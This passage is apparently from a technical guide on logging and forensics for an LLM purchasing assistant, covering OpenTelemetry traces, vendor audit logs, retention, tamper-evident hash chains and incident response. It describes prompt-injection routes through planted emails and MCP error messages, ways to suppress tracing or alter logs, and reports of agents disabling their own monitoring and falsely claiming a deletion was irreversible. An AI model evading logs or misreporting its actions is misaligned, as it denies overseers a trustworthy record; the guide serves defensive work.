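Asking the model afterwards why it acted gives even weaker evidence, because it generates a new answer from whatever text is now in the prompt. That answer can be wrong, as when the Replit agent falsely said that a deletion it had made could not be reversed. The log should store explanations separately from tool events so that nobody mistakes the model's description of an action for a record of it.

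## Capturing the events with OpenTelemetry and vendor audit logs

The orchestrator, the search service, the model gateway and the mail server all write records of Dana's request, and every record carries the trace ID `7c1e`. Each program has the ID only if its caller passed it on.

### How a trace ID travels

When Dana's question arrives, the orchestrator starts a trace with a random ID. It then adds a line like this to every call it makes to another service, in a format from the web standards body W3C:

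```
traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90d3b84f2690c1ee47ab35f812-b3d108ea5c274f96-01
```

The four parts are the format version, the trace ID (which the sample records shorten to `7c1e`), the ID of the calling span, and a flag that is 01 if the caller is recording the trace. The search service and the model gateway each read this line from the HTTP headers and start a span with the same trace ID and the caller's span as parent. If either calls another service, it sends the line on with its own span ID as the third part.

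MCP needs another carrier, because a client can also talk to a server on the same machine through a plain text stream without headers. The trace context therefore travels inside the message, in a field called `_meta`:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 42,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_mail",
    "arguments": {"subject": "Bank details updated"},
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e5a90d3b84f2690c1ee47ab35f812-5e9027bc41fa6d83-01"
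    }
  }
}
```

In the Model Context Protocol, names in `_meta` normally start with a domain name. The exceptions are `traceparent` and two related keys, because traces would break if each developer chose a different prefix.

Developers still have to connect the field to their tracing. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* explains that the Ruby development kit delivers the keys unchanged but doesn't depend on OpenTelemetry, so the developer has to pass the values to it. According to *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, the Strands Agents toolkit adds trace context to outgoing tool calls, but its server-side support covers only MCP servers running in the same process.

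A mail server that ignores the field starts its own trace. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) describes the result as two disconnected traces, one from the agent and one from the server. An investigator can still join them if both sides logged the MCP session ID and the request number (42 in the example). Otherwise, the investigator can only match them by the time and content of the call. A break in the middle of a chain also separates every later service from the original trace.

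A trace ID doesn't prove who made a call, since any caller can send any ID. The orchestrator should start a new trace for each browser request and ignore any `traceparent` the browser sends. By default, OpenTelemetry follows the caller's recording flag, so an attacker could send 00 to turn off tracing for their own request. The companion key `baggage` carries extra values, such as a user name, to every service in the chain, so the company should remove it from calls to outside MCP servers.

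### The span tree of Dana's request

When every service passes the context on, the request with the planted email produces this tree. The right-hand column shows the program that writes each span.

```
POST /assistant/chat                          orchestrator
└── invoke_agent purchasing-assistant         orchestrator
    ├── retrieval supplier-mail-index         orchestrator
    │   └── POST /search                      search service
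    │       └── embeddings embed-4            search service
    ├── chat model-a                          orchestrator
    │   └── POST /model                       gateway
    ├── execute_tool update_supplier          orchestrator
    │   └── UPDATE suppliers                  orchestrator
    ├── chat model-a                          orchestrator
    │   └── POST /model                       gateway
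    ├── tools/call send_mail                  orchestrator
    │   └── tools/call send_mail              mail server
    └── chat model-a                          orchestrator
        └── POST /model                       gateway
```

That makes 15 spans per request, compared with the minimum of seven, or 750,000 spans a day. The database and the model provider write no spans here, so their logs have to be joined to the spans using the transaction ID and the request identifiers.

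The tree covers one request. OpenTelemetry's span links can connect the requests in a longer attack by pointing from a span in one trace to a span in another. When the assistant reads Northmoor's contact address from the supplier record, the orchestrator could link that step to the trace of the request that last changed the address.

### What the conventions record by default

Names such as `invoke_agent` and `chat` come from OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI, an agreed vocabulary for spans and their fields, called attributes. The table lists the attributes that matter most to an investigator, drawn from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and the companion documents for agents and MCP.

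| Span | Recorded by default, where available | Recorded only if the company opts in |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | Agent ID and version, conversation ID, data source | System prompt, messages |
| `chat` (inference) | Provider, requested and returned model, response ID, stop reason, token counts | System prompt, input and output messages, tool definitions |
| `retrieval` | Data source, number of results requested | Query text, document IDs and scores |
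| `execute_tool` | Tool name, description and type, call ID | Arguments, result |
| `tools/call` (MCP) | Tool name, session ID, request ID, protocol version | Arguments, result |

With the default settings, the trace would show that Dana's request led to an index search, three model calls, a change to a supplier record and a sent email. It would not show the planted email's ID, the new account number or the sent email's recipient. Document IDs are also off by default, although they are much less sensitive than message text, and a builder has to switch them on separately.

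Some default fields can be wrong or missing. The software infers the provider name, which can be wrong because many companies offer models through an OpenAI-compatible interface. It records the conversation ID only when one is readily available, so an orchestrator that manages its own conversations has to add the ID.

Retries can also mislead investigators. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) explains that one inference span should cover the whole operation, including automatic retries, because otherwise a failed call followed by a quick success looks like one fast call. This is the right way to measure delays, but it hides the separate attempts, which an investigator needs to see. Spans for the individual HTTP requests, which the tree above omits, can record them.

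Holloran also warns about token counts. The conventions count cached tokens (repeated text that the provider has already processed) as input. OpenAI's count includes them, but Anthropic's `input_tokens` field leaves them out. Take the earlier cost attack, in which a planted message leads the assistant through 50 model calls and 1.61 million tokens. If the provider caches all the repeated text, the uncached part is at most

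$$7{,}700+49\times 1{,}000=56{,}700$$

tokens, or 3.5% of the total. A dashboard that copied Anthropic's field directly could miss the attack. The orchestrator has to add the cached tokens back before it writes the span.

### Turning on message text

With OpenTelemetry, an application can leave out message text (the default), write it on spans, or keep it in a separate store and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the separate store for production systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic. The text may also be too large for a span, since many monitoring products limit attribute size.

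For the purchasing assistant, the separate store can hold the full prompt, retrieval and tool records from the previous sections. The retrieval span then needs only a few fields:

```json
{
  "name": "retrieval supplier-mail-index",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "retrieval",
    "gen_ai.data_source.id": "supplier-mail-index",
    "gen_ai.retrieval.documents": [
      {"id": "mail-88214#1", "score": 0.84},
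      {"id": "mail-87960#1", "score": 0.79}
    ],
    "purchasing.record_ref": "records/7c1e/retrieval-1"
  }
}
```

The company defines the last field itself, because the conventions don't standardize how to write the reference. OpenTelemetry advises instrumentation libraries to run the upload step for every request, even when they don't keep the span. If the span is dropped, the reference is lost with it, so each stored record should also contain the trace ID.

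The environment variable that turns on capture of message text is easy to get wrong because sources give different names for it. Greptime gives `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT` with the value `true`, while Holloran gives `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT` with values such as `SPAN_ONLY` and `EVENT_ONLY`. A library that reads one variable will ignore the other without an error, and the company may not find out that the text is missing until it needs it. After each upgrade, someone should send a test question and check that its text appears in the telemetry store.

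### A standard that is still changing

A working group began OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions in April 2024 with fields for model calls. Version 1.37 replaced the separate events for each message with three fields, one each for the system prompt, the input and the output. Version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval.

In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved its GenAI conventions out of its main collection. Its *Moved* page directs readers to the new repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository had no official release by August 21. On December 4, Holloran found that everything in it still had the status "Development", which means names can change.

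OpenTelemetry's conventions have already changed. The April 2026 text uses `cache_creation` for tokens written to a cache, while Holloran's December article uses `cache_write`. Wang's overview also includes operations missing from the April text, including memory operations, which could help trace a poisoned memory.

Older libraries keep sending the old attribute names unless the developer opts in to the new ones. A search for `gen_ai.provider.name` misses every span that still uses `gen_ai.system`, and the investigator gets an incomplete list with no warning. The company should pin the version of each library and record which version of the conventions that library follows.

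Libraries also differ in how well they follow the standard. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) compared more than a dozen in May. OpenInference and Langfuse replaced the standard names with their own, Spring AI sent numbers as text, and OpenLIT put tool calls on the parent span instead of giving each its own. Groves works for Datadog, which competes with some of these products, and the libraries may have improved since. His advice to check the raw spans rather than trust a claim of compatibility applies to all of them. OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool can check the names and types automatically, but it can't verify whether the prompt contained the six chunks listed in the record.

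### What an investigator still has to add

Under the conventions, the output messages can record the tool-call arguments the model requested, and the tool span can record the arguments that were executed. The April text has no fields for several other things an investigator needs, and Wang's overview mentions no such fields either.

| Needed | What the conventions offer | What the company should add |
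|---|---|---|
| The exact text behind a document ID | ID and score | Version and text hash |
| Which chunks entered the prompt | Messages in the order sent | The origin of each part, and an `in_prompt` mark |
| What the user was allowed to search | Nothing | The permission filter and its age |
| Whether an injection filter ran | An event for scores of a model's answers | The filter's version, score and verdict on each part |
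| Who allowed the action | Nothing | Policy decision, approval and the approver's screen text |
| Whose authority the tool used | Nothing in the AI fields | User, acting application and token ID |
| What the model read after a failed tool call | A result field for successful calls only | The full error text |
| The matching entry in the other system | Nothing | Message ID or transaction ID |

Prompt injection can arrive through an error message, because an MCP server can return an "error" that contains instructions, and the orchestrator usually passes that text to the model.

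Wang recommends that companies add their own fields alongside the standard ones, so that ordinary monitoring tools can still read the spans. If the fields in the table go into the separate store, renaming an attribute won't affect them.

### What the vendors' own logs contain

A company can't add spans inside a service it buys, so it depends on the vendor's logs. The table is based on the vendors' 2025 documentation. Defaults change, so a customer should confirm them with a test question in its own account.

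| Service and log | On by default | Text of prompts and answers | Kept for | What the customer can't see there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, Purview audit | Yes | No | 180 days, longer with a suitable license and policy | The system prompt and the passages the model read |
| Amazon Bedrock, model invocation logging | No | Yes | As long as the customer chooses | Tools that run outside Bedrock, and the employee behind a shared account |
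| Google Vertex AI, Data Access audit logs | No | No | 30 days | What the user asked and the model answered |
| Google Vertex AI, request-response logging | No | Yes, for a share of requests that the customer sets | As long as the customer chooses | Requests outside that share |
| OpenAI Responses API, stored responses | Yes | Yes | 30 days | Requests sent with storage turned off |
| Claude Enterprise, audit log | Yes | No | 180 days | The conversation itself |

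Microsoft stores the text of a Copilot conversation in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, where authorized staff can find it with eDiscovery search. An investigator therefore has to combine this text with the audit record, but neither contains the assembled prompt.

Bedrock's logging setting applies to one account in one region. If the purchasing assistant ran in Frankfurt and the company had turned on logging only there, a thief with its cloud credentials could call models in another region and Bedrock would not log the text. Amazon's CloudTrail service would still record the caller's identity and the time of each call, but not the prompts. Its default event history goes back 90 days.

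OpenAI's audit log, which an administrator has to activate, covers account changes such as new API keys and logins. It can show who created a stolen key but not which prompts the thief sent with it. Anthropic's Compliance API gives Claude Enterprise customers access to conversations, which the audit log leaves out. Companies whose applications call Anthropic's models through the API have to record prompts and answers themselves.

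According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the coding assistants VS Code Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code can send telemetry to a system that the customer runs. VS Code Copilot sends traces, metrics and events for every agent interaction, but it leaves out prompts and tool arguments unless someone turns them on.

### The Copilot access that left no record

In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that Copilot could summarize a file without the audit log showing that it had used the file. The log entry for a conversation normally listed the file, but when he asked Copilot for a summary without a link to the document, the file was missing from the entry.

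An employee planning to leave could have read confidential files this way with little trace, and hidden instructions like EchoLeak's could have had the same effect. Korman found the gap by accident, so other users may have triggered it without noticing.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and completed a fix on August 17, 2025. It issued no CVE identifier, on the grounds that customers didn't have to install anything, and told Korman it didn't plan to notify them. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had described the same problem a year earlier.

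The fix did not restore the missing entries, so customers had a reason to know about the flaw even though they had nothing to install. For any period before August 18, 2025, a file's absence from the log doesn't prove that Copilot did not access it. Under the standard 180-day retention, the last affected records expired in February 2026. A company that keeps its audit records for years, for example because of a lawsuit, still has the affected records and should mark them as incomplete.

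A customer can repeat Korman's test in a few minutes by asking Copilot for a summary of a known file, once with a link and once without, and then checking that both audit entries name the file. Microsoft can change Copilot at any time, so one successful test isn't enough.

### In the application, at the gateway or in the target system

For an assistant that a company builds itself, there are three places to record events. Each misses something in the attacks described so far.

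| Event | Application | Model gateway | Target system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search results left out of the prompt | Yes | No | Only in the search service's own log |
| Model output | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dana's approval of the email | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden copy of an email to a second recipient | No | No | Yes |
| Mail read with a stolen connector token | No | No | Yes |
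| Model call with a stolen provider key | No | No | Only at the model provider |

Only the application can record why it assembled a prompt in a certain way and which rule allowed a tool call, and setting this up takes work. Greptime shows that one line of code produces standard spans for model calls made through OpenAI's Python library. But the application's own code often runs the tools, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to instrument those by hand. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says that instrumenting each new framework takes substantial engineering time, and describes tests in which AI agents do much of the work and engineers review it. An attacker who controls the orchestrator can also falsify whatever it records.

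A gateway is the quickest way for a company with many assistants to start logging, because it can record all their model traffic without changes to each one. Wang, whose employer sells a gateway, notes that it misses planning, retrieval, local tools and calls that bypass it. The company can keep its own applications from bypassing the gateway by blocking direct connections to model providers, but a thief with a copied provider key can still call from anywhere. The gateway also receives the prompt already assembled, so it can record the planted email's text but not which message the text came from.

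The target system's logs provide the best evidence of what happened to a record or an email. They don't include the prompt, however, and if the application uses a shared service account, they may not identify the employee involved.

Logging for the purchasing assistant should start in the application, because only there do Dana's question, the chunks, the policy decision and the approval come together. The mail and database logs come next, since they also show actions that bypassed the orchestrator. If the budget allows, the gateway can provide a second copy of the model traffic to check the first against. A company that can't change an old application should start with the gateway, even though the gateway won't record the search.

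The company also needs to detect when recording stops, because an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Every hour, the company can send a harmless test request that searches for a known document and emails a test address. This request needs two model calls and no database update, so it should produce 11 spans. If fewer arrive, or the mail server's log has no matching entry, the test raises an alert. The company can then catch a failure after losing about an hour of records, rather than when an investigator needs them.

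## Keeping the logs: volume, privacy, tampering and legal duties

A planted message can do harm months after it arrives. To investigate, a company needs records from the day the message entered the system, and those records also contain a lot of other people's mail.

### How much text the purchasing assistant produces

A token of English text takes up about four bytes. Each request involves three model calls of 7,700 tokens, so saving every prompt in full takes

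$$7{,}700\times 3\times 4\approx 92{,}000\ \text{bytes}$$

or 92 KB. With 50,000 requests a day, that comes to 4.6 GB a day and about 830 GB in 180 days, before compression, backups and search indexes.

Most of this is repetition. In the sample record, the system prompt and tool descriptions take up 11.5 KB of each prompt and are the same for every user. The six chunks take up another 19.2 KB, and all three prompts contain them. If the orchestrator stores each text once under its hash, a request adds only about 8 KB:

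- 3.2 KB for one chunk that no earlier prompt contained
- 0.8 KB for the question, the model's outputs and short tool results
- 4 KB for the compressed records of IDs, scores and hashes

That is 0.4 GB a day, or 72 GB over 180 days. The least certain of these assumptions is that only one chunk per request is new. If all six were new every time, each request would add 24 KB, and the 180-day total would be 216 GB.

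The monitoring system stores another 750,000 spans a day. At 1 KB each, they take up 0.75 GB, which is more than the evidence itself. The company can delete them after a few weeks because the separate store holds what an investigator needs.

This company's traces take up 72 GB, which would fit on a phone, so it has little reason to delete them to save disk space. A company with a hundred times the traffic would need 7.2 TB and might decide differently.

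### What sampling costs an investigation

Many monitoring systems keep only a random share of traces, which is enough to measure average response times. An investigator needs particular traces. If a company keeps a share $s$ of all traces at random, and $k$ requests were harmful, then

$$P(\text{at least one kept})=1-(1-s)^k,\qquad P(\text{all kept})=s^k$$

If there are three harmful requests and the company keeps 10% of its traces, it has a 27% chance of keeping the trace of at least one request and a 0.1% chance of keeping all three. To have a 95% chance of keeping all three, it would need to keep 98.3% of its traces.

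Sampling most hampers the investigation of attacks that span several requests. When an attacker changed Northmoor's contact address in one request and received the price list in another, the investigator needed both traces. At 10% sampling, the chance of having both is 1%. Sampling also makes it hard to find everyone affected. If 200 requests retrieved a planted message, about 20 traces would remain. The investigator could estimate the total from them but couldn't tell who made the other requests.

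A company can instead keep every trace that uses a sensitive tool and sample the rest. It has to define "sensitive" narrowly, because every request to the purchasing assistant updates a supplier record. Suppose the rule covers outgoing mail and changes to bank or contact details, and 2,000 requests a day match it.

| Policy | Traces kept per day | Storage for 180 days | Three harmful emails | Three leaks through an image address |
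|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 50,000 | 72 GB | All three on record | All three on record |
| Random 10% | 5,000 | About 7 GB | 27% chance of at least one | 27% chance of at least one |
| Sensitive tools, plus 10% of the rest | 6,800 | About 10 GB | All three on record | 27% chance of at least one |

The mixed policy works well for the harm it was designed for, but badly for an attack like EchoLeak, which needed no sensitive tool, or for a false answer from a poisoned data sheet. The orchestrator also has to hold each trace until the request ends, because it can't determine at the start whether the model will call the mail tool.

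The purchasing assistant should keep the full log of every request. A company that can't afford this should keep the IDs, hashes and policy decisions for every request, but the text for only a sample. An investigator could still find all 200 requests that retrieved a planted message.

Traces can also go missing when nobody has chosen to drop them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that earlier work focuses on making logs unchangeable, and also considers whether a log stays complete and fast under real load. If the logging service falls behind, the orchestrator can either continue without a record or stop. An attacker could flood the log to act unrecorded in the first case, or to shut the assistant down in the second. A reasonable compromise is to let searches continue but refuse sensitive tool calls until the log accepts records again.

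### The case for and against recording text

Investigators need the text because an indirect prompt injection is text. Metadata can show that Dana's request retrieved message `mail-88214` and changed a bank account, but not that the message contained the instruction to change it.

Privacy officers have good reasons to object to keeping these logs. The prompts contain mail from people who have never used the assistant and don't know it exists. Anyone who can read all the traces can also read passages from every buyer's mailbox, bypassing the permission filter. Staff may object because their questions show what they don't know, what they got wrong and how long they took. If employees expect a manager to read their questions, some will stop asking them or take them to a private chatbot that the company can't monitor.

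The log is also an attractive target. In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz took only minutes to find a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that was open to the internet without a password (Fortune, 2025). One table held more than a million log entries going back to January 6, with chat histories and API keys in plain text. A column called `span_name` suggests that the table stored trace data like the records described here. Anyone who found the database could also have run commands on it and had full control over its contents. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz limited its own queries and didn't establish whether anyone else had copied the data.

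Mistakes like this are common. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), an account of IBM's yearly study, reports that more than 20% of the organizations surveyed had a breach aimed at an AI model or application. Cloud misconfiguration was a root cause in 27% of these breaches, as often as compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins. Only 37% of breached organizations said they encrypt sensitive data both in storage and in transit.

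Insiders can also misuse logs. Natanzi and Tang list insiders with privileged access to logs and prompts among the attackers, and recommend separation of duties, approval workflows and key management to guard against them.

Malicious text can still be dangerous after it is logged. If an analyst asks an AI tool to summarize suspicious traces, the tool reads any instructions in a planted email, possibly with access to everyone's data. A log viewer that renders images could also send data out in the same way as the original answer. The viewer should therefore show only plain text, and an AI tool that reads logs should have no way to send anything out.

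On balance, a company whose assistant can send mail or change bank details should record the text. For an assistant that only answers questions about public manuals, metadata and hashes may be enough, because an attacker could do less harm with it. Either way, the company should tell staff what it records and commit in writing not to use the log to assess their performance.

### Ways to protect the recorded text

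| Method | What an investigator can still do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction: software removes names, numbers and similar details before storage | Read the rest, including most planted instructions | It can remove the attacker's account number, and it misses some personal data |
| Hashing: the log keeps only a hash of the text | Confirm a text already in hand, and find exact copies | Nobody can read an unknown text, and a thief can guess short ones |
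| Encryption, with keys in a separate system | Read everything once someone releases the key | A lost key destroys the evidence, and a thief with both parts can read it |
| Split stores: metadata in one place, text in another | Search the metadata at once, and read text with permission | The text store remains a target |
| Short retention | Read everything until the deletion date | Slow attacks outlast the log |

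Redaction is best for passwords and API keys, which investigators almost never need to read. For account numbers, consistent placeholders work better than blanks. If the software replaces an account number with `ACCOUNT-17` wherever it appears, an investigator can still see that the email and the tool call contain the same number. The orchestrator should hash the prompt before redacting anything, or the hash will not match the prompt that the model received.

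Hashing protects short texts poorly. A hash can't be reversed, but anyone can compute the hash of a guess and compare the two. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values. A computer that tests ten million a second needs

$$\frac{10^8}{10^7\ \text{per second}}=10\ \text{seconds}$$

to try them all. Long texts can have the same problem. If a thief has a supplier's standard quotation and lacks only the price, the unknown part is a few digits long, however many pages surround it.

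Adding a random value, known as a salt, to each text before hashing stops the thief from using a table of hashes computed in advance. But if the salt is stored next to the hash in the log, the thief can still guess texts and check each guess. A keyed hash prevents this because computing it requires a secret key that the company keeps elsewhere. Equal texts produce equal keyed hashes, so investigators can still search for copies.

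Encryption preserves the most evidence. The logging service encrypts each text with its own key, and a separate key service stores the keys, so someone who steals only the log database gets unreadable text. To read a trace, an investigator requests the keys and a second person approves. The key service records each release, giving the company a list of who read what.

This arrangement also makes deletion easier, because destroying a key makes every copy of the text unreadable, including copies in old backups. Each text should have its own key, rather than each user, because the orchestrator stores each chunk once for all requests. If a chunk were encrypted with Dana's key, destroying that key to delete her data would make the chunk unreadable in everyone else's traces.

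The purchasing assistant should combine split stores with encryption, redact passwords and keys, and use keyed hashes wherever a hash will outlive its text.

### Showing that nobody changed the log

Encryption hides the text but doesn't stop someone from deleting or replacing a record. Append-only storage helps prevent this by accepting new records and refusing to change or delete existing ones until a set date, even if the request comes from the account that wrote them. An administrator of the storage service may still be able to shorten that period, so the people who run the assistant shouldn't also administer its log storage.

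A hash chain makes changes visible when they happen anyway:

1. The logging service gives each new record $r_i$ the next number, $i$.
2. It joins the previous record's hash, the number and the new record, and computes a hash of the whole:

$$h_i=H\bigl(h_{i-1}\,\|\,i\,\|\,r_i\bigr)$$

3. It stores the previous hash and the new one with the record. The first record has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues use the fixed word "GENESIS" in its place.
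4. A checking program later repeats the calculation from the first record and reports the first mismatch.

Take `cfg-118`, the record of Priya's change to the injection filter. Suppose someone later edits it to hide what she did.

| Record | Stored previous hash | Stored own hash | Own hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cfg-117` | 91c2 | 4be0 | 4be0 |
| `cfg-118`, edited | 4be0 | a6f9 | 1d52 |
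| `cfg-119` | a6f9 | 58b7 | 58b7 |

The check fails at `cfg-118`. If the editor also replaces `a6f9` with `1d52` in that record, the check fails at `cfg-119`, which still lists `a6f9` as its predecessor. The checker in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' tool calls, reports whether it found an altered record, a wrong predecessor or a gap in the numbering.

Someone who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recompute every hash from that point on, leaving no mismatch in the chain. The defense is an anchor, a copy of the latest hash stored where this person can't change it, such as append-only storage at another company. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which applies the method to robots controlled by language models, points out that the time between anchors determines how much recent history an attacker can remove unnoticed. It suggests anchoring after every privileged action where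 the risk is high. The purchasing assistant handles about 5,000 requests an hour, so hourly anchors would leave up to 5,000 requests open to rewriting. An extra anchor after each change of bank details would add little overhead.

Rahman and Kim also make tampering harder with a keyed chain, in which each link is computed with a secret key that only the agent's runtime holds. Someone who gains access to the stored records can't recalculate the links. But deleting the last hundred records leaves a shorter chain in which every remaining link is valid, so the company still needs an anchor to detect the deletion.

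Even a chain with anchors proves only that the records haven't changed since the logging service wrote them. If a compromised orchestrator reported a false recipient for an email, the chain would preserve the false recipient. The numbering also wouldn't show a gap if code that never called the logging service sent an email. Comparing the orchestrator's records with the mail server's log can reveal both problems.

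Chains can also conflict with deletion, because removing an old record breaks the link to the next one. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by erasing the encrypted text and keeping the row. The row's hash covers a digest of the content, not the encrypted text, so the chain remains valid. The erasure becomes a new entry in the chain. A builder who copies this design should use keyed digests, because otherwise someone could recover a short deleted text by guessing.

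Companies will find few tested examples of tamper-protected logs to copy. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found few reports of traces with such protection.

### Keeping the assistant away from its own log

The assistant must have no write access to its log or to its monitoring settings. Otherwise an attacker could plant a message instructing the model to change a bank account and then delete the record of the change. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers OpenAI's October 2026 report that agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

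In Rahman and Kim's design, only the trusted code that performs an action can write to the log, and it does so when the action runs. The purchasing assistant can follow the same rule:

- The orchestrator's code writes the records, using a credential that can add records but not change or read them.
- The database account behind `update_supplier` has no rights on the log's tables.
- Changes to the sampling rate, the filter thresholds and the capture of message text go through a reviewed software release, which no tool of the assistant can start.

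To test this, an engineer can try to delete a test record with each tool's credential. Every attempt should fail and create its own log entry. The separation should also apply to people. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* points to two controls in SP 800-53, the security catalogue of the US standards institute NIST. AC-5 separates duties among staff, and AU-9 protects audit records from unauthorized change and deletion.

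### How long to keep the records

The retention period should depend on how long attacks stay hidden. In intrusions that Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time before discovery was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Attackers using the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. Kutscher warns that investigators with the usual 90 days of logs cannot see how such an attacker got in.

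IBM's figures are much higher. The 602 breached organizations in its 2026 study took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld. A few very long cases can raise an average a lot while barely changing the median, and the two companies studied different groups of victims. Neither figure is specific to attacks on LLM applications, so they are only a rough guide.

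They do show a weakness in the 180-day retention that several vendors use by default, which is three days shorter than IBM's average.

For the purchasing assistant, different records can have different periods:

| Records | Keep for | Storage | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of prompts, chunks, outputs and tool results | 190 days | 38 GB | Covers IBM's average and most espionage cases in Mandiant's figures |
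| IDs, hashes, policy decisions and approvals | 400 days | 80 GB | Covers the longest case above |
| Indexing events, and changes to memories or supplier records | As long as the content is in use, plus 400 days | Small | Old content can still cause harm |
| Everything connected to an open investigation | Until the case closes | Varies | Deletion would destroy evidence |

If several prompts use the same stored chunk, the company has to count the 190 days from the most recent use. For example, if a chunk from January also appears in a prompt in June, deleting it in July would leave the June trace incomplete.

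The last row of the table requires a hold, a setting that stops automatic deletion for chosen traces, documents and users. An investigator should set it as soon as they suspect a breach. Without a hold, a company that takes 64 days to contain a breach loses another 64 days of its oldest records, which may show how the attacker got in.

### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must keep the systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Providers are the organizations that develop a system and put it on the market or into service. Deployers, the organizations that use such a system, must keep these logs for the same minimum period (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both rules cover only logs under the organization's control, and both allow for other periods under EU or national law,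 particularly data protection law. A company that builds an assistant for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

Six months last between 181 and 184 days, so a setting of 180 days is slightly too short.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An assistant that gets new models and tools every few months may soon lose that exemption.

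The purchasing assistant is probably not high-risk. The Annex III areas that National Law Review names include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not ordinary purchasing. That could change if the company used the assistant to rate its buyers, because such use would be close to the employment category. If the assistant became high-risk, the company would also have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it, and inform the provider and the authorities about serious incidents.

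The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order operators it supervises to keep data and documents it needs to check compliance. The same hold that preserves logs for an investigation would also work for such an order.

### Data protection law and breach deadlines

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the purchasing assistant's log, whatever its risk class, because the log contains personal data. GDPR sets no fixed number of days, but a company may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, so it should write down why it chose 190 days for text and 400 for metadata. Published figures on how long attacks stay hidden are a stronger reason than the chance that the data might be useful someday. GDPR still applies if the company replaces names with codes but can match the codes to people.

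If a leak puts people at risk, the company has to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours (Arendt, *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*) and focusing the duty on higher-risk breaches (European Parliament, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*). The bill is separate from the AI Omnibus and isn't law. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the present definition of personal data and will next negotiate with the Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Until a new law applies, companies should plan for 72 hours. Some also face separate deadlines under cybersecurity or financial rules.

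The quality of the log affects whether a company can meet this deadline. If 200 searches returned a planted message, one investigator needs about 33 hours to read every trace at ten minutes each. This deadline allows only three eight-hour days, and even the four in a 96-hour deadline would fall slightly short. If the log shows that the message reached the model's prompt in only 60 of those cases, the work takes ten hours. The GDPR lets a company send what it knows first and add details later, so the first notification can state how many requests remain unchecked.

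## Reconstructing an incident step by step

A company that has 72 hours to report a leak can't spend them inventing a procedure. Natanzi and Tang still count incident response for LLM systems among the field's under-specified problems, but the records described so far support a workable order:

1. Stop automatic deletion and pause the tool that did the harm.
2. Copy the affected index entries, saved memories and current configuration.
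3. Establish the harmful act from the log of the system where it happened.
4. Trace it back through the tool call, the model call and the prompt to a chunk and its document.
5. Search forward for every other request that the document reached.
6. Remove the planted content and close the route it used.
7. Report what is known and what is still open.

### Where published guidance differs

Guidance differs on whether containment should come first. CoSAI's framework recommends making forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft advises "Containment before investigation", with the investigation running in parallel. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also recommends containing the incident before scoping it, but says containment should be reversible. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) gives example targets for a critical incident of under 15 minutes to begin containment, under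 four hours to remove the cause and under eight hours to restore service.

A team can avoid much of this conflict by sorting containment actions by how they affect the evidence. Pausing the mail tool changes one setting and leaves every record intact, but deleting a document, rebuilding the index or resetting a memory can destroy the only copy of the planted text. For LLMs with memory, CoSAI lists a memory reset as a containment step above its line about forensic copies, so a team following the list in order would erase the evidence before copying it.

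The guides also start with different steps. CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection begins with a scan for known attack patterns and ends if the scan finds nothing. EchoLeak and ReLeak both got past detectors, so investigators shouldn't close a case because of a clean scan if an email was actually sent. Microsoft's playbook starts with who used the assistant and when, which suits an alert with no known harm.

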